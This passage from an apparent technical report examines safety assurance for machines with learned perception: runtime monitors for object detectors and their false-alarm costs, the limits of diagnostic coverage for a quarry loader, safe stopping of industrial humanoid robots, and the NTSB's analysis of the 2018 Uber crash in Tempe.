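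The program does not classify what it finds. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a vehicle can avoid collisions if it knows the total area that obstacles occupy, without knowing which obstacle is which. Leaving out classification makes the program simple enough for engineers to analyse. They illustrate the kind of guarantee they want with a condition under which the program always finds an obstacle:

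y ≥ ax + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the LiDAR. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.05 m on the loader, a person lying down, 0.25 m high, meets the condition at any distance up to 10 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the loader could approach that person at about 20 km/h and still stop in time, so the yard's limit of 10 km/h leaves a good margin. The same calculation is impossible for the camera network because nobody can state the conditions under which it always finds a person.

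The program processes about 170,000 laser points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small computer, which would fit within the tenth of a second allowed for computing in the harvester example. The guarantee holds only under stated assumptions, including that data always arrive complete and on time. Bansal and colleagues deliberately inserted the detector's failures in their simulations, so these tests show how the channel responds to a miss but not how often real detectors produce one.

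### What a threshold costs

Every monitor that gives a score needs a threshold, and TRIM's test results show how the choice of threshold affects the monitor's errors. Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on 6,019 frames from 150 drives of 20 seconds each, about 50 minutes of driving in total. The detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead of the car in 918 frames, and had missed none there in the other 5,101. The table converts the published rates into numbers of frames.

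| Misses caught | Frames with a miss that pass unnoticed | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 23.9% | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 184 | 50.2% | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 92 | 64.2% | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 46 | 75.9% | 3,872 | 18% |
| 99% | 9 | at least 91.9% | at least 4,688 | at most 16% |

Lowering the threshold catches more misses, but adds more and more false alarms for each extra one caught. Raising the share of misses caught from 50% to 80% adds about five false alarms per extra miss caught, and going from 90% to 95% adds 13. An alarm raised at random would be correct 15% of the time, so the monitor adds almost no information at the 99% setting.

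Several false alarms in a row would cause only one stop, so the car would not stop 1,219 times in 50 minutes at the mildest setting. It would still make little progress if almost a quarter of the harmless frames triggered an alarm. The loader might do better, because the test counted distant cars as well as people, and a person a few metres away reflects many more laser pulses than a distant object. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism that can work alone.

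How many needless stops a machine can tolerate depends on its work. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates a break-even rate for monitors on robots that a learned model controls, which is the false-alarm rate above which interventions do more harm than good. One monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, well above its break-even rate of 1.01%. The calculation measures harm and benefit in terms of completing tasks, and a manufacturer protecting people would accept more interruptions. Manufacturers also can't assume that a monitor's false-alarm rate will stay the same on new data. The researchers had chosen a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, and the rate rose to 7.25% on new data.

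### Unusual images and wrong outputs

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued that researchers were often testing monitors on the wrong task. The usual test measures whether a monitor can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but for safety it needs to separate wrong outputs from right ones. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images can raise needless alarms when the network handles them correctly, and can miss the network's errors on familiar images. In one example, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the classifier still got more than 80% of them right.

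The experiment paired each of three collections of small pictures with nine sets of unusual images. Each set contained new kinds of object, degraded pictures, or pictures altered on purpose to fool the network. With two networks, this gave 54 test cases. The researchers knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector and count the network errors it missed. It did best on new kinds of object, but even there it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were tested on detecting unfamiliar images or wrong outputs.

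The networks in that experiment assign one label to a whole picture, which is simpler than finding people in a scene. Dario and colleagues tested monitors on an object detector, the runway detector. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. A second used the image statistics described above. The third compared the features of each reported runway with the ranges found in correct training detections.

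They reported errors caught and correct results rejected as shares of all images. This table converts those figures to shares of all wrong results and all correct results, respectively.

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Detector features | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

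Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would also catch about a fifth of the errors, so the checks of operating conditions and image statistics were barely better than chance on these images. This supports Guérin and colleagues. Checking the operating conditions is still useful because it keeps the detector within the limits its developers designed it for. The image statistics were more useful when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the image-statistics monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is a reasonable response to a faulty camera.

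The experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues is closer to the loader's problem, because it deals with missed people. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, found 64.3% of the 10,777 people in their test set of 2,693 photographs. Three scores that measure how unfamiliar an image is were little better than chance at predicting which photographs contained a missed person, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543. The photographs resembled the training data, and the detector's failures had little to do with novelty.

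Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. Its AUROC was 0.929. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with about 65% in photographs selected using the scores for unfamiliar images. Training on known failures evidently helps a great deal. A variant with the same labels and features but a simpler method of comparing the features reached 83.7%, so the design matters less.

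Even so, the detector missed about 15% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted as safe. The monitor's AUROC fell to 0.803 on unfamiliar kinds of image, including drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad-weather photographs. The detector found 34.2% of the people in the unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. The paper's conclusion gives this share as 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, but its own results for the unfamiliar kinds contradict that. Bad weather is the most relevant category for a quarry, and there the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%.

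Published scores for object detectors can also leave out missed people. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) follows the field's standard benchmark, which scores a monitor only on objects that the detector has reported with enough confidence, so overlooked objects are not counted. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) introduces a benchmark that does count overlooked objects, but only those of unknown kinds. The loader's detector can also miss a familiar kind of object, such as a person in ordinary clothes.

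### Whether a catch rate can count as diagnostic coverage

A monitor that caught 90% of missed people would not bring the loader's detector below the ceiling for PL d. A manufacturer might want to count that catch rate as diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that self-checks detect, and 90% would count as medium. But the detector missed people in 2 × 10⁻³ crossings per hour, so the monitor would leave 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour uncaught, 200 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, it would have to catch more than 99.95% of the misses, and TRIM was already close to useless at 99%.

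A better monitor might reach such a figure in a test, but the figure would depend on the test data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows this for image classifiers, with thresholds set so that 95% of familiar images pass. The model that did best on earlier test sets let through 21.2% of their unfamiliar images, but 65.0% of those in a new set. With the same monitors, using cleaned versions of 11 existing sets lowered the average share let through from 22.6% to 12.2%.

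An engineer can list the ways a relay fails, create each fault on a test bench and check whether the self-test detects it, but no such list exists for images. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that developers have plenty of ordinary data for measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate, but no dataset that represents everything outside the intended scope. They can therefore compare monitors with each other but cannot justify a figure for the proportion of out-of-scope inputs that a monitor will catch.

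The paper does allow credit for simple checks whose effect developers can estimate. In its example, half of all uses outside the intended scope occur because a vehicle has left Germany, and a position check detects 99% of these. The developer can then claim that the check detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses (0.5 × 0.99). The loader's manufacturer could claim similar credit for checking that the machine is inside its yard, but that check cannot reveal that the detector has missed a worker in a rain cape.

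The monitor may also fail at the same moments as the detector. Suppose people cross the loader's path a million times, 990,000 times in clear conditions and 10,000 times in heavy dust. The detector misses 99 people in clear conditions and 900 in dust, or about one in a thousand overall. The monitor catches 98 of the 99 misses in clear conditions but only 450 of the 900 in dust, because dust obscures features that both it and the detector rely on. A test in clear weather would show a 99% catch rate, but the actual rate in the yard would be 55%.

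Dario and colleagues found a similar pattern in a monitor that used the detector's features. It caught 20% of the errors on their ordinary test images, but only 6% under heavy noise, when the detector was nearly always wrong. Under that noise it also rejected 46% of the few correct results, so it did worse than chance. They explain that such a monitor depends on the detector and is sensitive to the same disturbances. Another likely reason is that this monitor examines only reported runways, so it has nothing to examine if noise hides the runway completely.

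Using separate sensors and training data should reduce this overlap, but it is hard to prove by how much. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say there is no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are hard for every system to interpret. They call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates and conclude that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million.

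The manufacturer could try to avoid the assumption by measuring the combined system in real yards. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99.95% of misses, it would need about 6,000 independent misses, all caught by the monitor. At one miss per 1,000 crossings and two crossings an hour, this would take three million hours of operation, or a year and a half for a fleet of 1,000 loaders each working 2,000 hours a year. Someone would also have to identify every miss by other means, and retraining the detector could make the result obsolete. Staged crossings would be quicker, but the result would still depend on which situations the testers chose. A measured catch rate is useful for choosing between monitors and finding their weak spots, but it cannot replace diagnostic coverage in the PL calculation.

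### Letting the simple channel carry the safety claim

Engineers can avoid this problem by not relying on the learned detector or its monitor for safety. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, write that systems with learned components typically need a safety concept that takes responsibility away from those components. A simple, conventional channel can be the last layer of defence, and the more sophisticated layers should ideally work so well that the machine never needs it. If the loader kept its laser scanner for stopping and used the network only to slow down early, it would stop suddenly instead of gently when the network missed a person.

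Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep the running plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system guarantees a safe stop. Only the shutdown system has to meet the required level of dependability. The limitation system is still worthwhile because it almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

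A nuclear shutdown system can rely on conventional measurements, but the loader has to perceive people. Bloomfield and Rushby see a dilemma here. Guards without machine learning are potentially assurable, but their interventions are crude and may be unacceptable in use. Guards that use machine learning may behave acceptably, but nobody can yet assure their perception. A crude guard also restricts the machine when it does not intervene, because the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it.

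The amount of working time lost therefore depends on where the loader is. On the haul road, a scanner might stop it five times in an eight-hour shift for fallen rocks or parked trucks. If each stop takes two minutes to clear, the loader loses about 2% of the shift. At the pile, the same scanner would prevent the loader from filling its bucket.

Changing the task may be easier than improving the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated learned perception if it ran on an isolated track instead of sharing its route with pedestrians. The quarry could surround the pile with light beams that stop the loader whenever someone walks in. Engineers would need a conventional way to let the loader through without letting a person in undetected. If people enter twice an hour and stay for five minutes each time, the loader stands still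 for a sixth of the hour. The operator would also have to make sure that the area is empty before every restart.

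## Whether an industrial humanoid robot can be stopped safely

The quarry loader's scanner, monitor and light beams all protect people by stopping the machine. This works because a loader with its brakes on stays where it is. A humanoid robot walks on two legs and has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If its motors lose power mid-step, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

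In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a preprint from August 2026, Ding, Cui and two colleagues looked for the exact point at which the usual safety methods stop working on such a robot. The team, from a Siemens research group in Princeton, New Jersey, surrounded a humanoid with conventional safety equipment and followed the stop command from the sensor to the robot's legs.

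### Three ways to stop a machine

EN 60204-1, the European standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to rest.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, and removes it once the machine has stopped.
- Category 2 slows the machine in the same controlled way but leaves the power on afterwards.

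The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so it always ends with the motors unpowered. This reflects what Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive assumption, that a machine without power is harmless. They point out that a passive safe state needs no energy or computation to maintain.

Stopping the robot by cutting its power is also easy to certify. The part that cuts the power is usually a contactor, a heavy switch that opens when it loses its control current, so a broken control wire also stops the machine. Engineers fit two contactors in series and have the controller check that both have opened.

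### The Siemens robot cell

The robot, a Unitree G1 EDU, carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. The conveyor encloses most of the workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side. If anything interrupts the curtain, or someone presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the workspace sends the robot a stop command by radio.

The radio link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and treats a late message as a failure. A second controller, software running on the robot's computer, receives the stop command and passes it to the program that keeps the robot balanced. The robot then stands still with its motors on until an operator resets it. It also has a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles, but the researchers leave the sensor out of their safety argument because nobody has established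 how reliable it is.

They built and ran this system but did not calculate its failure rate. For comparison, they used a published Siemens calculation for the emergency stop of a conventional machine.

| Stage | Conventional machine | Dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain and emergency-stop button |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller |
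| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, software controller and balancing program |
| Total | | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |

The conventional total is low enough for PL e. An engineer could calculate the figures for the humanoid cell's first two stages from the failure data of its own devices, but there is no such data for the third stage.

### The fail-passive gap

Contactors make a conventional machine safe, but a humanoid relies on its balancing program, which has to keep working for as long as the robot stands. Ding and colleagues call the resulting hole in certification the fail-passive gap. The balancing program is proprietary, and nobody has established its failure rate, its diagnostic coverage or what it does when something breaks. The robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware, so the software controller has no safety rating either. However, engineers can program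 the controller by a standard industrial method, which narrows the gap to the step where the controller passes the command to the balancing program.

The gap would exist even if a programmer had written every rule for balancing, because a walking biped falls when it loses power. As with the driverless loader, only part of the difficulty comes from learning.

It is also unclear which stop category the robot's halt belongs to. The researchers tentatively compare it to category 1, but say that someone would first have to verify how the robot stops and whether its power eventually goes off. If the motors stay on, the halt fits category 2 better and would not qualify as an emergency stop under EN 60204-1. If the power does go off, a robot left standing will probably collapse. Agility Robotics' Digit, an earlier humanoid, has a category 1 stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop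 without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Such a stop only postpones the fall unless the robot first moves into a position that is stable without power.

The light curtain, emergency-stop button, safety controller and radio link all carry over to the humanoid, because they only have to get the stop command to the robot. Speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot as a person approaches so that it always has enough room to stop, carries over only in part. The Siemens team left this method for future work, and argues that existing results on it help to decide when to demand a stop but not to carry one out on legs. The team makes the same argument about power and force limiting, which restricts how hard a robot can press against a person. These limits do little about a fall, because the force comes from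 gravity.

A robot that brakes too sharply can lose its balance, so a harder stop is not necessarily safer. The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air it has to finish the step first. The time it needs to stop therefore depends on when in its stride the command arrives.

### Stopping time and distance

In the slowest case, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds to respond, the controller's input module 10, the controller 40 and the radio link 39, a total of 100 milliseconds. The robot then takes up to 20 milliseconds to receive the command and up to a second to come to rest. Ding and colleagues calculate a total of about 1.1 seconds. The robot accounts for more than 90% of that time, and it is the part of the system that nobody can yet certify.

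ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective equipment, converts the time into a minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard:

S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking, and T is the total stopping time. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through the beams before the curtain responds, and is 0.13 m for a curtain that detects objects 30 mm across. With T at 1.12 seconds, S is 1.9 m.

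The preprint gives no distance for the cell, and 1.9 m may be too short. The radio link is set to wait up to 192 milliseconds for a message before reporting a failure. Using that figure instead of 39 milliseconds raises the total time to 1.27 seconds and the distance to 2.2 m. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could cover another 0.6 m in that time. If it then fell forwards, it could reach further by up to its own height, which the formula does not account for.

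The researchers tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a network cable and stopped the controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The researchers say this matches their time budget, although the longest permitted wait, reception and stopping time add up to only about 1.2 seconds.

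Twelve successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fell in one of every five stops would have a 7% chance of passing all 12 trials. The team has not yet reported how often the system stops the robot needlessly, or how far the robot travels while stopping from different speeds.

### Detecting a failure without a safe response

Detecting a dangerous failure counts towards diagnostic coverage because the controller can then put the machine into a safe state. Whether a humanoid's controller can do this depends on what has failed. If the radio link is lost, for example, the robot can still balance, so it can respond by standing still.

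Suppose a self-test finds, in mid-step, that the position sensor in one knee has stopped working. If the controller cuts the power, the robot falls. Stopping in a balanced position and continuing to walk both require the knee, so any available response may end in a fall, even though the self-test worked perfectly. A test that detected 99% of such failures would have high diagnostic coverage, but it would prevent injuries only if the robot could then respond safely.

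For now, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the robot's walking speed within the range from which it can recover, limiting how often the system triggers a stop, and physically protecting people on the assumption that any fault in the balancing program will make the robot fall.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot could also check continuously whether it can still stop safely, and act before it loses that ability. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to do this for a G1 on a similar carrying task. They simulated a stop from thousands of moments in the task and recorded whether the robot fell or hit something. At the strictest setting, the network flagged 99.4% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also wrongly flagged 38% of those from which a stop would succeed. On data from the physical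 robot, it flagged 94.1% of the unsafe states and 30% of the safe ones. Raising the floor friction in simulation reduced the share of unsafe states flagged at the ordinary setting from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot trips when its feet cannot slip.

Sun and colleagues claim that a detection rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, which corresponds roughly to PL d. SIL 2 permits up to one failure in 100 demands only for protection that a system needs about once a year or less. A robot's stop function must instead meet a limit on failures per hour, and a percentage measured on simulated states cannot establish that rate. The August preprint, which shares three Siemens authors with Sun's paper, is more cautious. It accepts that such a monitor can reduce the risk, but not that the monitor alone provides a certifiable argument.

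*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) added a response for when the robot cannot stop upright. One network estimates the probability that a stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable in each of the last five readings, which cover about a tenth of a second. Otherwise the motors switch to damping, in which they only resist movement, so the robot falls more slowly than it would without power.

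In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. In a separate test on walking like that in the training data, 797 stops ended in a fall, and the rule had approved 31 of them (3.9%). It also refused 9.7% of the stops that would have succeeded. On the recorded human movements, which were less like the training data, requiring the two networks to agree still let through 18.5% of the failing stops.

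Long and colleagues then ran 150 trials on a physical G1, 30 for each of five movements. The stop failed in 28 trials of the hardest movement and in one to three trials of each of the three easiest. For the second hardest, the paper reports a 50% failure rate, but its list of counts shows only one failure in 30. The 50% figure is closer to the 70% found in simulation. The team had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the networks' readings. The trials are therefore weak evidence that those readings are accurate.

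A false alarm only delays a loader, but it could also make a humanoid fall. In the simulations, 2.1% of stops from walking ended in a fall. At that rate, a robot that stopped needlessly ten times a shift while walking would fall about once every five shifts. The simulated robot walked at up to 3 m/s, and a slower one should fall less often.

### Sitting down, fences and wheels

Agility unveiled a new model, Digit 5, in September 2026. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate safety controller that makes the robot move around people, stop or sit down if someone comes too close. Sitting down could make it safe to cut the power, since a robot resting securely on the floor no longer has to balance. The descent would then be a genuine category 1 stop. But Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and needs working legs to lower itself. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in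 Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The video does not show what would happen if a knee failed.

In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, says that its 80 kg robot first tries to recover its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If it can't, he says, it collapses onto itself. That would keep the fall within a small area, but the claim comes from the manufacturer.

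A fence protects people however the robot falls. Mint reports that Agility's robots already work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. A robot still needs to be sitting or supported before anyone goes in to repair it. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that a cage is impractical in aisles where people also work, which is where the company wants to use Digit 5.

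Other manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which lowers its centre of gravity, and the company's co-founder says the robot will not fall. A wheeled robot that stays upright without power can use an ordinary category 0 stop, but it cannot climb stairs.

### A standard planned for 2028

Existing standards do not cover industrial robots that have to balance. The British standards body BSI explains that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces.

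ISO is preparing a type-C standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. It will apply to robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which includes four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The standard is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into particular applications.

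ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's February 2026 report *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028. After the launch of Digit 5 in September 2026, TecnoAndroid reported that the draft was still under committee review and that ISO's 89 voting members had not yet voted on it. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the ISO standard as a European standard. Manufacturers would gain a presumption of conformity from the European standard only once the Official Journal cites it.

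Agility plans to give customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally by the end of that year. It expects the robot to carry a CE mark. On that schedule, the company will have to show by other means that the 129 kg robot can reach a safe state when its balance fails.

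## The 2018 Tempe crash: a harmful decision with no broken part

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg while she was pushing her bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, and its software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Investigators found no broken part comparable to a failed knee sensor that causes a humanoid to fall.

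The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB reconstructed those seconds from the car's records.

### The last six seconds

The test software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, and classified each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where each object would go and planned the car's movement accordingly. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

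| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane | None |
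| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

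The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already been slowing slightly, but only for a planned right turn at the next junction.

### How reclassification erased her movement

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That error alone might not have been fatal, because a car should also avoid a bicycle or an unknown object moving into its lane. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

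Suppose a person is walking at 1.4 metres per second and a system records their position every half second. Successive positions are 0.7 metres apart, and the system can calculate the person's speed and direction from any two of them. If it treats the person as a new object at each reading, it has only one position for each object, which doesn't show whether the person is walking or standing still.

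The software filled this gap with assumptions, which the NTSB calls goals, about each class of object. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. This explains the alternation in the table. Herzberg was crossing the lanes on foot, but the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the lane next to the car.

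The software also assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing. According to the NTSB's more detailed description, it could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere if it had continuously tracked them as a pedestrian and measured their speed, though the NTSB also says that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Because the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, it lost the only information from which it could have predicted her path.

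*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that the pedestrian needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (0.64 m) to clear the car, which takes about half a second at a normal walking pace. The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the impact. Braking from then on at about 1.5 m/s², no harder than drivers brake for a traffic light, would have delayed the car by that half second.

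### Why the car did not brake

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 22 m from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it needed a deceleration of

a = v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed deceleration to increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. At that rate, the car would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left.

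When avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms would otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The loader's monitor involves the same trade-off between missing people and stopping needlessly.

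After the one-second delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin slowing the car gradually. It would therefore not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact.

Removing the delay alone would have had a modest effect. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, within Uber's original limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 50 km/h instead of 63 km/h. Uber later allowed deceleration to increase faster, at up to 20 m/s² per second instead of 5. With both changes, the car would have hit her at roughly 35 km/h, a speed at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

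Uber gradually removed action suppression after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so that result does not show how often the car would have braked needlessly at 72 km/h.

### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign legal fault. It concluded that this crash was probably caused by the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her mobile phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

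The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and concludes that the company did not adequately recognise this risk or take effective measures against it.

Several company decisions had made the safety driver more important. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the drivers, even though it had identified 18 drivers who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The division that ran the tests had no safety department or formal safety plan.

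Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph (69 km/h), Volvo's stated upper limit for avoiding pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

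Uber already knew that people crossed the road in such places. It trained its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them. However, Uber had not adequately provided for jaywalkers in the software.

The NTSB lists the company's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It also lists Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs. Macrae, who analysed 48 documents about the crash, likewise argues that the causes were social and organisational as well as technical. An attentive driver might have prevented the death, but the software would still have misclassified Herzberg and mispredicted her path.

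### A precise meaning for algorithmic failure

De Koning includes algorithmic failures in her 2025 summary of the six limits on conformity, but does not define the term. The working definition used for the loader, a harmful output from an algorithm that runs as built on working hardware, needs two clarifications to fit the Tempe crash. "As built" has to mean the program computes what its developers designed or trained it to compute. This excludes the mistyped distance in the loader's code, but includes Uber's deliberate one-second delay. An output also has to count as harmful if it would have caused harm had nobody intervened. Otherwise, the same error would not count whenever an attentive safety driver prevented the harm.

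*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure as a situation in which a system no longer performs its intended function. By that definition, Uber's software failed if its function was to drive without hitting people, but not if its function was only to follow Uber's rules for tracking and braking. A manufacturer can therefore keep a crash like this from counting as a failure by specifying only what the program does and not what it is for.

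Algorithmic failures can occur at different stages of the software, and the table shows where they occurred in Tempe. A perception error is a wrong account of what is there now, a prediction error is a wrong account of what will happen next, and a decision error is an unsafe choice of action given those accounts.

| Stage | Error in Tempe | Uber's change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Classed a pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" | Newer software that classified her correctly in a simulation |
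| Prediction | Expected her to stand still or move along a lane | Kept earlier positions after a change of class and allowed for crossing anywhere |
| Decision | Withheld braking, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash |

An investigator can separate these errors by correcting one stage at a time. If the software had continuously classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could have measured her speed and might have predicted that she would cross. If it had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted the same path even while classifying her as a bicycle. If only the decision stage had been corrected, the car would still have braked too late to prevent the collision under Uber's braking limits, but the impact could have been less severe.

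Uber's simulation suggests that the combined changes would have been enough. With software from September 2018, the simulated car classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different unexpected event.

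The first error probably involved machine learning, since developers usually train the components that classify objects. The NTSB mentions the role of machine learning in developing such systems, but does not establish that a learned component misclassified Herzberg. The other errors followed from rules that engineers could state and change: discarding the old positions, giving jaywalkers no goal, and waiting one second. An algorithmic failure therefore does not require machine learning, although learning makes such failures harder to find and correct.

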